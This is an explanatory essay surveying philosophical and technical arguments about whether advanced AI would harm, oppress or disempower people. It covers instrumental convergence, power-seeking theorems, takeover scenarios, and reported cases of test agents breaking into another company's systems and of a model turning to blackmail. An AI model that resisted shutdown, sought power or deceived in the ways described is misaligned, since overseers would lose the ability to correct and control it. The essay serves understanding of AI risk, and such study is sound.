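# Would advanced AI have reason to kill or oppress people, or keep them for amusement?

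## What does it mean for an AI to have a reason to harm people?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A superintelligence would go well beyond that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice. For more than twenty years, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about what such a system would do with people if it became strong enough to overrule them. Some expect it to leave people alone, because machines have no hatred or greed to act on. Others reply that even without hatred, a machine with ordinary goals could achieve them better if people were gone, because people use land and energy and can switch machines off. Still others think that an AI in power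 would keep people alive because it cared about them a little, found them useful, or took an interest in them as people do in pets. All these positions depend on what it means for a machine to have a reason to act.

### Goals without feelings

A person's reason for hurting someone usually has a feeling behind it, such as fear or resentment. Writers on AI risk mostly use a definition that doesn't require feelings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system as planning towards a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which is the goal. Nobody supposes that a chess program longs for checkmate, but it fits this description well enough, because its moves still tend towards checkmate when the opponent or the opening changes.

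PlaNet, an agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how the selection can work. It uses three learned models. One estimates the current state from past observations and actions, another predicts which state will follow a given action, and a reward model predicts the score each state will earn. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the states and total reward each would produce, and refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals. If the reward model represents some condition of the world, that condition is a goal in the functional sense, and no step in the procedure requires an emotion.

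A system has a reason to do something when doing it raises the chance of an outcome the system favours. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. For a delivery robot, delivering the parcel could be a final goal and charging its battery an instrumental one.

An AI does not need to be conscious to have a reason to harm people. Rendall and colleagues call it a common misconception that only a conscious AI could pose a threat, because training produces strategic behaviour whether or not the AI experiences anything. The AISafety.info page *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* describes a program that only answers questions, placed in a loop that repeatedly prompts it for the most effective decision and carries that decision out. The program is now part of an agent, and it is hard to see how the loop could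 have made it conscious.

People disagree about whether a competent AI must also have goals. The LessWrong post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* treats skill at long projects and desire-like behaviour as more or less the same thing. One reply is that a system good at working out how to maximise X need not pursue X, since it might answer questions about Y just as readily. That seems right for a system that only answers questions. But once someone fixes the question and connects the answers to actions, the whole arrangement steers towards X, and its danger depends a good deal on what X is.

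*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more general doubt about the functional definition. It examines two ways of detecting goals, observing a system's behaviour and probing its internal states, and concludes that neither yields an objective measure. On this view, calling a system goal-directed only means that a formal model fits it well. A good fit is enough for many purposes. Anyone betting against the chess program, for example, should assume that it plays to win. But a good fit is not enough to identify a system's goal when two different goals fit the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems improve, because a system with some other goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

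### Why the acquired goal can differ from the intended one

Developers train a language model rather than writing a goal into it line by line. They first train a large neural network to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then fine-tune it, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, a reward function learned from those judgements scores further outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent, which takes a series of actions instead of giving a single answer, can learn in much the same way from rewards for completed tasks.

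Training can reward the wrong behavior. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, and the human judges rewarded this because it looked like a successful grasp.

An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In another experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting keys was always worthwhile. When researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it went on skilfully gathering keys it had no use for. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: a system's skills carry over to new conditions, but it pursues a different goal from the one intended. Better predictions of the world would not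 necessarily help, because they would also make an agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Rendall and colleagues distinguish *what* a system does from *why* it does it. Training rewards the behaviour, which many different goals could produce.

These toy cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how often large models acquire unintended goals or how bad those goals would be. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much, if at all, existing networks without an explicit planner plan towards goals.

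A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, though usage varies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* is quoted by the security association ASIS International, also include conflict with the intentions of users or of society. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a strand of research on avoiding takeover that counts a model as misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. None of these definitions implies malice, and the key collector is misaligned under the first. Alignment with a developer also does not guarantee safety for everyone else. A fully aligned AGI would serve malicious goals if the people directing it held them, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?*, but the motive would belong to those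 people.

### Three sources of harm

Active hostility means wanting people dead or harmed as a final goal. An everyday parallel is a man who poisons his neighbour's dog out of spite. A burglar who poisons the same dog to stop it barking has an instrumental reason, because the dog's death helps him get into the house. Rendall and colleagues illustrate harm as a side effect with an example from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which the manager of a hydroelectric project floods a valley that contains an anthill. The manager is indifferent to the ants, meaning he has no preference about what happens to them.

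These cases differ in how each person would react if the victim had left the night before. The spiteful neighbour would go looking for the dog, the burglar would be relieved, and the manager would not notice that the ants had gone.

Indifference is also compatible with instrumental harm, and the literature often fails to distinguish the two. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that the risk from AI comes from indifference and illustrates it with pigs in cramped cages and an anthill in the path of a motorway. The farmer and the road builder may feel equally little, but only the farmer needs the animals for the plan to work, and a small detour would save the ants. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Caplan (2016) quotes in a written exchange, describes a case like the farmer's in the best-known sentence in this debate. He imagines a machine that maximises the number of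 paperclips and writes that it does not hate you, "but you're made out of atoms that it can use". He offers this as a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the ways people might die along similar lines. AIs might kill because killing helps them to seize or hold power, or because their industry destroys what people need to live. They might also actively want people dead. Eden reports that informed writers dismiss this last possibility as fantasy because human traits would not appear spontaneously in a machine. Redwood Research also thinks it unlikely, but suggests that an AI could pick up a lasting preference about people, possibly a nasty one, because they are so prominent in its training.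 The argument from anthropomorphism therefore does not quite rule out hostility.

### What could happen to people

An AI in power could do things other than kill everyone, and arguments for one outcome often don't support another. For instance, an AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep some people alive but no evident reason to let them vote.

| Fate | What happens | Do people still decide their own future? |
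|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human being dies | Nobody is left to do so |
| Mass death | A large share of humanity dies | Only if the survivors hold or regain power |
| Oppression | People live under coercion that harms them | No, for as long as it lasts |
| Disempowerment with survival | People live, perhaps in comfort, without control | No, permanently |
| Being kept | An AI deliberately maintains some people for purposes of its own | Only as far as the AI allows |

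The rows overlap, and authors define the categories differently. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicidal" for events that kill all or almost all humans, which includes extinction and the worst kind of mass death. Redwood Research counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years, and counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their consent into extremely different people. Under that rule, an AI that rewired every brain to approve of it would count as having killed everyone, even though they would all still be biologically alive.

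Disempowerment means people permanently lose the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this could happen amid material prosperity, and without any sudden disaster, if people gradually handed over decisions and lost every realistic means of taking them back. Takeover is the narrower case in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power against human wishes. Carlsmith (2023) makes the same distinction in *Scheming AIs*, allowing that people could end up disempowered even if no individual AI was aiming at it.

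Whether disempowerment is always a catastrophe is a further question about value. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith assumes that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly everyone would be a catastrophe. He concedes that someone optimistic about the future the AIs would build could disagree.

### Supposing that an AI could do it

Whether an AI could overpower humanity is a question about capability, security and politics. What it would do with people afterwards is a question about motive, and the usual way to isolate it is to grant the power for the sake of argument. Redwood Research begins with the words "Suppose misaligned AIs take over" and only then asks how many people would die. In terms of probability, for any one person:

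P(death through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(death, given takeover)

If an AI takeover had a 10 per cent chance of happening and half of humanity died in it (both figures are invented), the average person's risk of dying that way would be 5 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover near zero can still argue about how many people would die in one.

Estimates of whether an AI would harm people depend on whether we suppose that it *could* overpower humanity or that it *has* taken over. Only the first supposition includes AIs that have the means to take over but never use them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the common view that an AGI whose final goals matched human ones would not disempower humanity, because doing so would conflict with those goals. The AIs that do take over would therefore tend to be those whose goals already clash with ours, so an estimate that starts from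 takeover should be more pessimistic than one that starts from ability alone.

Even when people agree on the supposition, they can be arguing about different things, and those who warn of the danger sometimes invite this confusion. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is an instrumental goal, but "want to get rid of people" sounds like loathing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) attributes the whole fear to the idea of a machine that desires something, and asks whether a machine can desire anything.

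In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow responded in a blog post, *Computers Don't Want* (2025), that a computer follows instructions and has no wants or desires. He worried less about AI developing "its own hostile agency" than about people misusing it or trusting it too much. But Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a different sense. They explain in the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adapts when obstacles appear. Such an AI may or may not have human-style feelings, and their argument does not require it to have them or to be hostile.

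Fortnow acknowledges that the book proposes to reason about AI *as though* it had desires, but he rejects this as putting metaphor in place of mechanism. In his view, goal-oriented behaviour is a property of a system's training and not evidence of independent agency. The two sides do disagree here, but their disagreement is not about hatred. The key collector's attachment to keys was also a property of its training, yet predicting where it would go next required taking the keys into account.

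## Why do some researchers think AI would have no wish to harm us?

Fortnow objected to the word "want". Other sceptics accept the word and agree that a machine can steer towards outcomes, but they argue that ruling people or getting rid of them would not be among those outcomes. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has no worries about human extinction. The arguments for this kind of confidence start from different ideas of what intelligence is, and some of them conflict.

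### Natural selection and the urge to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear a robot uprising confuse thinking with wanting. In *We’re told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is a competition, so human reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources. He argues that a designed mind could lack that desire. It could just as well resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to cook themselves for people to eat. Shermer's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) quotes an earlier piece in which Pinker accuses AI pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

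LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make the same case with animals in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Horns help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight, and LeCun and Zador think the same is true of intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so LeCun and Zador attribute the males' fighting to testosterone. They also think the survival instinct doesn't come from intelligence, since natural selection built it into even the simplest organisms.

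Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Animals seek dominance and avoid death because natural selection favoured ancestors that did.
2. Intelligence by itself supplies no goals.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.
4. Therefore AI systems will have no urge to dominate and no fear of death.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen gives another reason to expect the difference to last. He observes that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so everything it does bears on its survival, whereas an AI system makes answers for other people. If the power failed, the system would stop and do nothing to get the power back, because the data centre's staff look after the electricity and the supply plays no part in the system's decisions. This is a fair description of a chatbot, but it fits an AI agent less well if someone asks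 the agent to run the data centre.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show that a machine has no inherited drive, but not that inheritance is the only way to get one. People can want to complete a stamp collection, for example, though natural selection never gave anybody that urge. An AI might acquire competitive habits by learning from human writing. It might also work out, without any instinct, that it can't finish a job if somebody switches it off.

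A Human Progress essay on HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, quotes another of Pinker's examples. He remarks that we already know of a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without the conquistador's defect, namely women. A footnote adds that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals. This qualification seems to me more important than the joke, because the example separates intelligence from the wish to conquer but not from the wish to go on living. A powerful machine could be dangerous merely because it refused to let anyone switch it off or correct it.

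### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disagrees that AI has escaped natural selection. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that selection requires a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer successors depending on those traits. It doesn't require genes. AI systems vary, developers build new ones out of old ones, and buyers drop the ones that perform badly. According to *The selfish machine*, an essay by a critic, Hendrycks claims that this process is already under way through competition among companies and armed forces, and that it will make AI systems selfish like other evolved creatures.

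Suppose two firms hand their purchasing to AI agents. One agent asks permission before each large order and never misleads a supplier. The other orders without asking and sometimes misleads suppliers, and it gets better prices. The second firm grows, and its competitors buy the same agent. Eventually most purchasing agents are pushy and deceptive, although no one set out to make them that way. Rendall and colleagues apply the same argument to military AI. States that want influence will commission the most powerful systems, and systems that don't prioritize gaining power will probably lose out to those that do. They think this could lead to catastrophe even if each system did what its owners intended.

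Human Progress answers that AI development looks much more like the domestication of animals. Developers, like breeders, decide which systems get to "reproduce", and they choose friendly and obedient ones. Heylighen agrees, arguing that AI systems survive by being useful, which makes them submissive to the point of flattery. AI systems do flatter people, as we would expect if developers had been breeding them for approval.

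But domestication produces whatever the breeder wants. People have bred fighting dogs as well as lapdogs. An army choosing between two AI systems for planning attacks has no reason to prefer the gentler one. Breeders can also only select for what they can see, which is why the judges of the simulated claw rewarded a grasp that merely looked successful.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Human Progress accepts that a Darwinian contest would produce ruthless machines, and gives the example of "Robotic Park", the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's imaginary sealed factory in which millions of robots fight for control and the winners reproduce. It also accepts that AI systems could go feral, as domestic animals sometimes do, if they escaped and copied themselves, so it suggests banning self-replicating AI. The dispute is therefore largely about how much control people keep over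 which systems multiply. Developers still choose which models to train and release, and there have been few generations so far, both of which favour the domestication picture. That picture would become less convincing if people left more of these choices to markets or AI systems.

### Tools whose aims people set

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, denies that AI systems have independent goals, though he has suggested that something like AGI may already exist. In a September 2026 interview with Mounk, he calls AI systems very general tools and promises to object whenever anyone credits them with intentions. He puts extinction by AI in the same class as an alien invasion, as something he can't rule out but doesn't worry about.

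Kaplan's argument assumes that AI systems are tools, and that a tool has only the aims its makers and users give it. It follows that if nobody gives AI systems the aim of hurting people, any harm must come from misuse or bad workmanship. Kaplan expects plenty of such harm. He compares AI products to a toy that a child chokes on because the manufacturer never considered the danger, and he wants proper testing and controls. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, he blamed an incompetently built test environment. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun similarly blames such incidents on leaky sandboxes, the enclosures meant to keep a program under test away from other computers.

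A hole in the fence explains how a dog got out of the garden, but not why it went for the neighbour's chickens. Kaplan could fairly reply that the testers had set the agents a cyber-attack exercise with the safety controls off, so the aim came from people and only the method was a surprise. But the method is still what matters to anyone in the way.

The sceptics have proposed ways to limit the methods an AI uses to reach its goals. The French report *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* explains that LeCun favours "objective-driven AI", which pursues an objective set by people and has guardrails built into its design. Human Progress argues that developers should give future systems goals as limited as a chess program's. A chess program about to deliver mate doesn't resist being unplugged, because its goal covers only one game, or even one move.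 Future systems' goals should likewise apply only while the system is running, and people should always be able to change them with new instructions. Developers might also add a clause that cuts the system's reward to zero if it ever resists shutdown.

These are sensible things to want from a machine, but a developer who trains a neural network can't simply write them in. Heylighen, an ally of the sceptics, explains part of the reason. Zador and LeCun mention the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, as a rule that people could set for machines. Heylighen doubts that such a rule would help much, because people don't agree on what harm is. They might disagree, for example, about whether a program that must never harm anyone should refuse to say where to buy junk food.

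The clause about shutdown has a different weakness. Training can penalize resistance only when overseers detect it, and those penalties might or might not discourage resistance that goes unnoticed.

The tool argument also depends on what sort of AI people build. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, with little defence, that nobody can soon build an AI smarter than people without giving it the ability to develop and pursue long-term goals. If that assumption is false, developers could build a brilliant adviser that answers a question and then stops. I think this is the sceptics' best point, but it helps only if developers are content with advisers. In Kaplan's own account of the Hugging Face test, one program launched about a thousand agents and gave each a problem to work on. That program may still be a tool, but the longer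 a tool works without supervision, the more of its intermediate aims it has to choose for itself.

It also matters how careful the makers are. In 2018 Pinker thought the disaster stories were self-refuting, because they required people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI and stupid enough to put it in charge without testing it. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险* reports on an open letter of September 2026 in which he still says that the doom scenarios are based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he admits that he underestimated language models and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them, and he counts poorly constrained AI agents among the dangers he takes seriously. That admission weakens the case for relying on engineers to make AI safe.

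### Many values instead of one

In a thought experiment that Heylighen credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the paperclip machine has only one value. Heylighen argues that no successful mind could work that way.

Heylighen begins with the example of a poisonous berry. Natural selection eliminates animals that eat it, but an animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits it out and survives. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection and reject a bad move before it kills the animal. Evolution has produced many of them, from pain and thirst to curiosity and a sense of fairness. Each responds to its own circumstances, and nothing in the animal combines their responses into a single score. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers a diet an hour later. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as a strength, because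 when one selector favours something extreme, others tend to counteract it.

Could a superintelligence throw out this jumble and calculate the best action directly? Heylighen says no, because there is too much to calculate. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and he takes a game to last about 60 turns, which gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The possible 500-word answers to a question, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, number 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰. Outside a game, there is no limit at all on what might happen next. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the frame problem. Any mind that copes with the world has to ignore almost all of it, and on Heylighen's account values decide what deserves attention.

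Language models took their values from human writing. They choose each word from those that such writing makes plausible, so they pick up people's sense of what is relevant and decent along with their knowledge. Heylighen says that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible will never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing people write about factories makes that a plausible answer. By contrast, a machine that cared only about paperclips would have to list everything that could interfere with production, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and it would never finish.

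He argues that intelligence in the real world needs many values to narrow the search, and that language models get their values from people. He concludes that these models will neither maximise one quantity nor use monstrous means to reach an ordinary end.

The chess example undermines his argument. Chess programs can't examine all 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, so they look some way ahead and estimate the rest. They still beat every human player while pursuing nothing except a good result. A program can therefore play single-mindedly even though the search is too large for it to play perfectly. Likewise, a machine wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice an engineer about to switch it off.

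Having many values doesn't make a creature gentle, either. Humans have all the selectors, yet Heylighen mentions our wars, coups and poisonings. He attributes these to our inherited drive for dominance, and he may be right. If so, any safety in AI would come from lacking that drive rather than from having many values.

The sceptics also disagree somewhat about what human writing teaches a model. Heylighen thinks that training text rarely contains plans for murder or theft, since authors mostly propose things their readers can accept. Human Progress describes the same text as full of what scheming, treacherous people say and do, and uses that to explain why a model turned to blackmail in a simulated office drama. Whichever description is better, the most plausible way to continue a story about treachery is often more treachery. Heylighen seems to see this problem, since he allows that an AI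 trying to save a user's job might dig up compromising facts about the user's boss, and he relies on extra training to prevent it.

Training can also have the opposite effect. Heylighen warns that the harder developers push a system to maximise one measure, the more it will look for loopholes, and this can happen when they reward an agent for completing tasks. His argument is therefore most convincing for a model that mainly imitates human writing, and becomes less convincing as training relies more on reward. It succeeds as an objection to treating the paperclip machine as a description of today's chatbots.

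Pinker argues that balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means are part of intelligence. If an AI were told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level and it flooded a town, he would call it stupid. But an AI can balance only the goals it has, and if protecting the townspeople isn't one of them, getting better at balancing won't add it. Rendall and colleagues also point out that an AI could understand what its designers wanted and still follow the objective they gave it.

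### Would a more intelligent AI be a better one?

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. People who worry about AI rely on it heavily, and so does Pinker when he says that intelligence doesn't come with a wish to rule. The HAL essay even uses the word "orthogonal". Heylighen rejects the thesis for language models. A sceptic can't easily agree with both Pinker and Heylighen, because the thesis implies that intelligence alone makes a system neither cruel nor kind.

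Some people hope that it does bring kindness. They suggest, as Rendall and colleagues put it, that a superintelligence might adopt the values we ourselves would hold if we were impartial and ideally rational. The hope needs several things to be true:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. A mind that recognises a moral truth will act on it.
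4. Those truths forbid killing or oppressing people.
5. Therefore a superintelligence would not kill or oppress people.

Philosophers dispute whether moral truths of this kind exist and whether intelligent minds would converge on them. Even the claim about killing and oppression is less certain than it seems, since a perfectly moral machine might strongly object to how people treat farm animals. But the weakest step in the argument is probably the one from knowing moral truths to acting on them. Rendall and colleagues say we can't be sure a superintelligence would act on moral truths even if it recognised them, and they cite *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) by their co-author Leonard Dung.

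Dung considers two arguments that a superintelligence must have good goals. One is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, so a mind can't be highly intelligent but hopeless at moral reasoning. He replies that this misreads the orthogonality thesis, which is about a mind's goals. A machine might reason superbly about ethics while pursuing other goals, just as a con man may know exactly what honesty requires and still lie.

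The other route combines moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it. On this view, a superintelligence would know the moral facts and therefore be motivated to act on them. Dung thinks this misunderstands what internalism implies. We can imagine a machine that predicts every moral verdict a wise person would give but has no motivation to act on any of them. An internalist may say that the machine hasn't really made moral judgements, but that only affects how we describe its state of mind. Someone could still build the machine, and it would be just as capable. Even if a machine did have some motivation to avoid wrongdoing, it may be too weak to prevent it, as it is when people do things they believe are wrong.

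Heylighen cites studies in which language models became better at moral reasoning as they became better at reasoning in general. He says that recent chatbots seem to have reached the top of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from self-interest through convention to universal principles. This is mildly encouraging, since a model that couldn't follow a moral argument would be hard to guide with one. But Kohlberg's scale grades the reasons people give rather than how they act, so a con man would do well on it too.

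In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon give a different objection to the orthogonality thesis. They argue that the standard case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us and escape our control is about general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The claim that these machines could have any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a goal. A generally intelligent person can question whether a goal is worth having, and a machine with the same breadth could presumably question whether making paperclips is. If it couldn't, we would have less reason to think it superior to us in every respect. Müller and Cannon conclude that in either case the two claims don't form a sound argument.

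The objection applies to anyone who says that an AI would match people at everything, including moral reflection, without explaining why that reflection wouldn't change its goals. But a single sense of "intelligence" may work for both claims. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander cites a study in which one general factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Those tests measure skill, so skill can be general without including any judgement about final goals, and overpowering people would mostly take planning, persuasion and engineering. A machine that did question its goals would also need a standard to judge them by, and the most obvious source is what it already values. If it values only paperclips, it will probably conclude that paperclips are worth making.

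The orthogonality thesis, however, is only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. How often training would produce one is a separate question. Heylighen's point that language models learn values and knowledge from the same texts is about that question, so it could be right even if the thesis is true.

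## Could harmless-looking goals still give an AI reason to take power?

The best-known argument about AI risk applies even if training never produces an AI with a monstrous goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made it in 2008, using the example of a robot that plays chess. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his prediction that, without special precautions, the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". The robot would do these things because they help it win, even though nobody programmed it to do them.

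Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as instrumental convergence. He argued that certain instrumental goals would be useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and he expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. Thorstad examines this version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

### From clean water to power

Suppose a town builds a capable AI whose final goal is to keep the river clean for the next fifty years. If somebody switches the AI off in the second year, it can't clean the river after that, so it has a reason to stay on. If somebody gives it a new goal, such as attracting tourists, it will do less for the river. The AI judges that change by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent it. Money, electricity and computing power would let it remove more pollution and prepare for more kinds of accident. It could also protect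 the river better if the council couldn't cut its budget or license a tannery upstream.

Tarsney observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that most of these instrumental goals are forms of power or ways of getting it. The people who can switch the AI off can take all of them away at once. These people are therefore an obstacle to its goal of fifty years of clean water, even though it has nothing against them.

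Goals that look compatible can clash for the same reason. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they become rivals.

The instrumental goals can also conflict with one another. Bostrom's list includes becoming more intelligent, but Salib and Goldstein (2025) point out in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that an AI building a more capable version of itself couldn't be sure the new version would share its goals, just as people can't be sure the AI shares theirs.

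Human Progress's chess program has no reason to resist being unplugged, because its goal covers only one game. But a limited goal can still lead an AI to seize resources, as in an example from Bostrom that Salib and Goldstein retell. An AI makes exactly one million paperclips, as it was told to, but can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking until it has turned the solar system into counting equipment. This story works only if the AI will use any amount of resources to become slightly more certain, since an AI that needed only 99 per cent certainty would stop much sooner.

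### Power as a number

LeCun, Zador and Pinker suspect that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human habits onto them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a mathematical answer. They used a Markov decision process, a standard reinforcement learning model in which an agent acts to move between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward.

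Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from state s, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. The definition fits the ordinary use of "power" fairly well. A rich person has a lot of power because money helps with many goals, while a person tied to a chair has very little.

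A small case shows why this matters for shutdown. An agent can accept shutdown, which leaves it in a single end state called Off, or it can stay on and choose among three other end states. Whichever it enters, it remains there for ever, and it cares only about the long run. Suppose the four rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have zero probability. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Off is best with probability 1/4, and staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on leads to n end states, the probability is

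P(staying on is best) = n/(n + 1)

With nine end states this is 90 per cent, and with 999 it is 99.9 per cent.

The agent also has more power if it stays on. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (That this equals the probability above is a peculiarity of the even spread.)

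The argument also works without random draws. Any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Off gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they write that "most" reward functions favour an option. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements favour the option with more possibilities as favour the one with fewer.

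The result applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters one final state, whereas moving away leaves thousands of end states possible. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid immediate death, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

### What the theorems leave open

The agents in these proofs see the whole state of their world and follow optimal policies, which even superhuman systems rarely do in complicated environments, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The proofs also require the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one. The general result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. A less patient agent might prefer a state that gives a high reward now.

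Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes the assumption of optimality and extends the result to any "retargetable" decision procedure. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if somebody could redirect it towards other outcomes by changing its settings. Turner also finds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. In the thesis, he put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. But he has also argued that trained systems do not optimise for reward, and Clark thinks this caution applies to the theorems too.

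Even in the model, gaining power isn't always worthwhile. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which it would be a detour under most reward functions. This is possible because power in the model is an average across goals, so a few goals that benefit enormously can raise it even when most goals are better served by other options.

Resistance to shutdown also costs nothing in the small case. Suppose that it costs an amount c, with rewards still spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of goals that favour staying on falls from 3/4 to

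3/4 − c + c⁴/4

At a cost of 0.25, this is barely more than half. Adding end states can't raise the share above 1 − c, so even in a world full of opportunities, nearly every goal favours staying on only if the cost of resistance is close to zero.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a weaker conclusion than Turner. He asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose, and finds that it would lean towards keeping its desires unchanged and towards options that leave it more choices later, though neither is guaranteed. He finds no bias towards survival, and puts the odds that the agent will act to promote its own survival at no better than even.

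In the small case, the odds are also even when n = 1, because a random goal is as likely to favour Off as the single alternative. Survival becomes valuable when staying on lets the agent choose again later. *Misalignment or misuse?* sets Gallow's objection aside for a related reason. His paper is mostly about single decisions, whereas a dangerous AI would make a long series of them.

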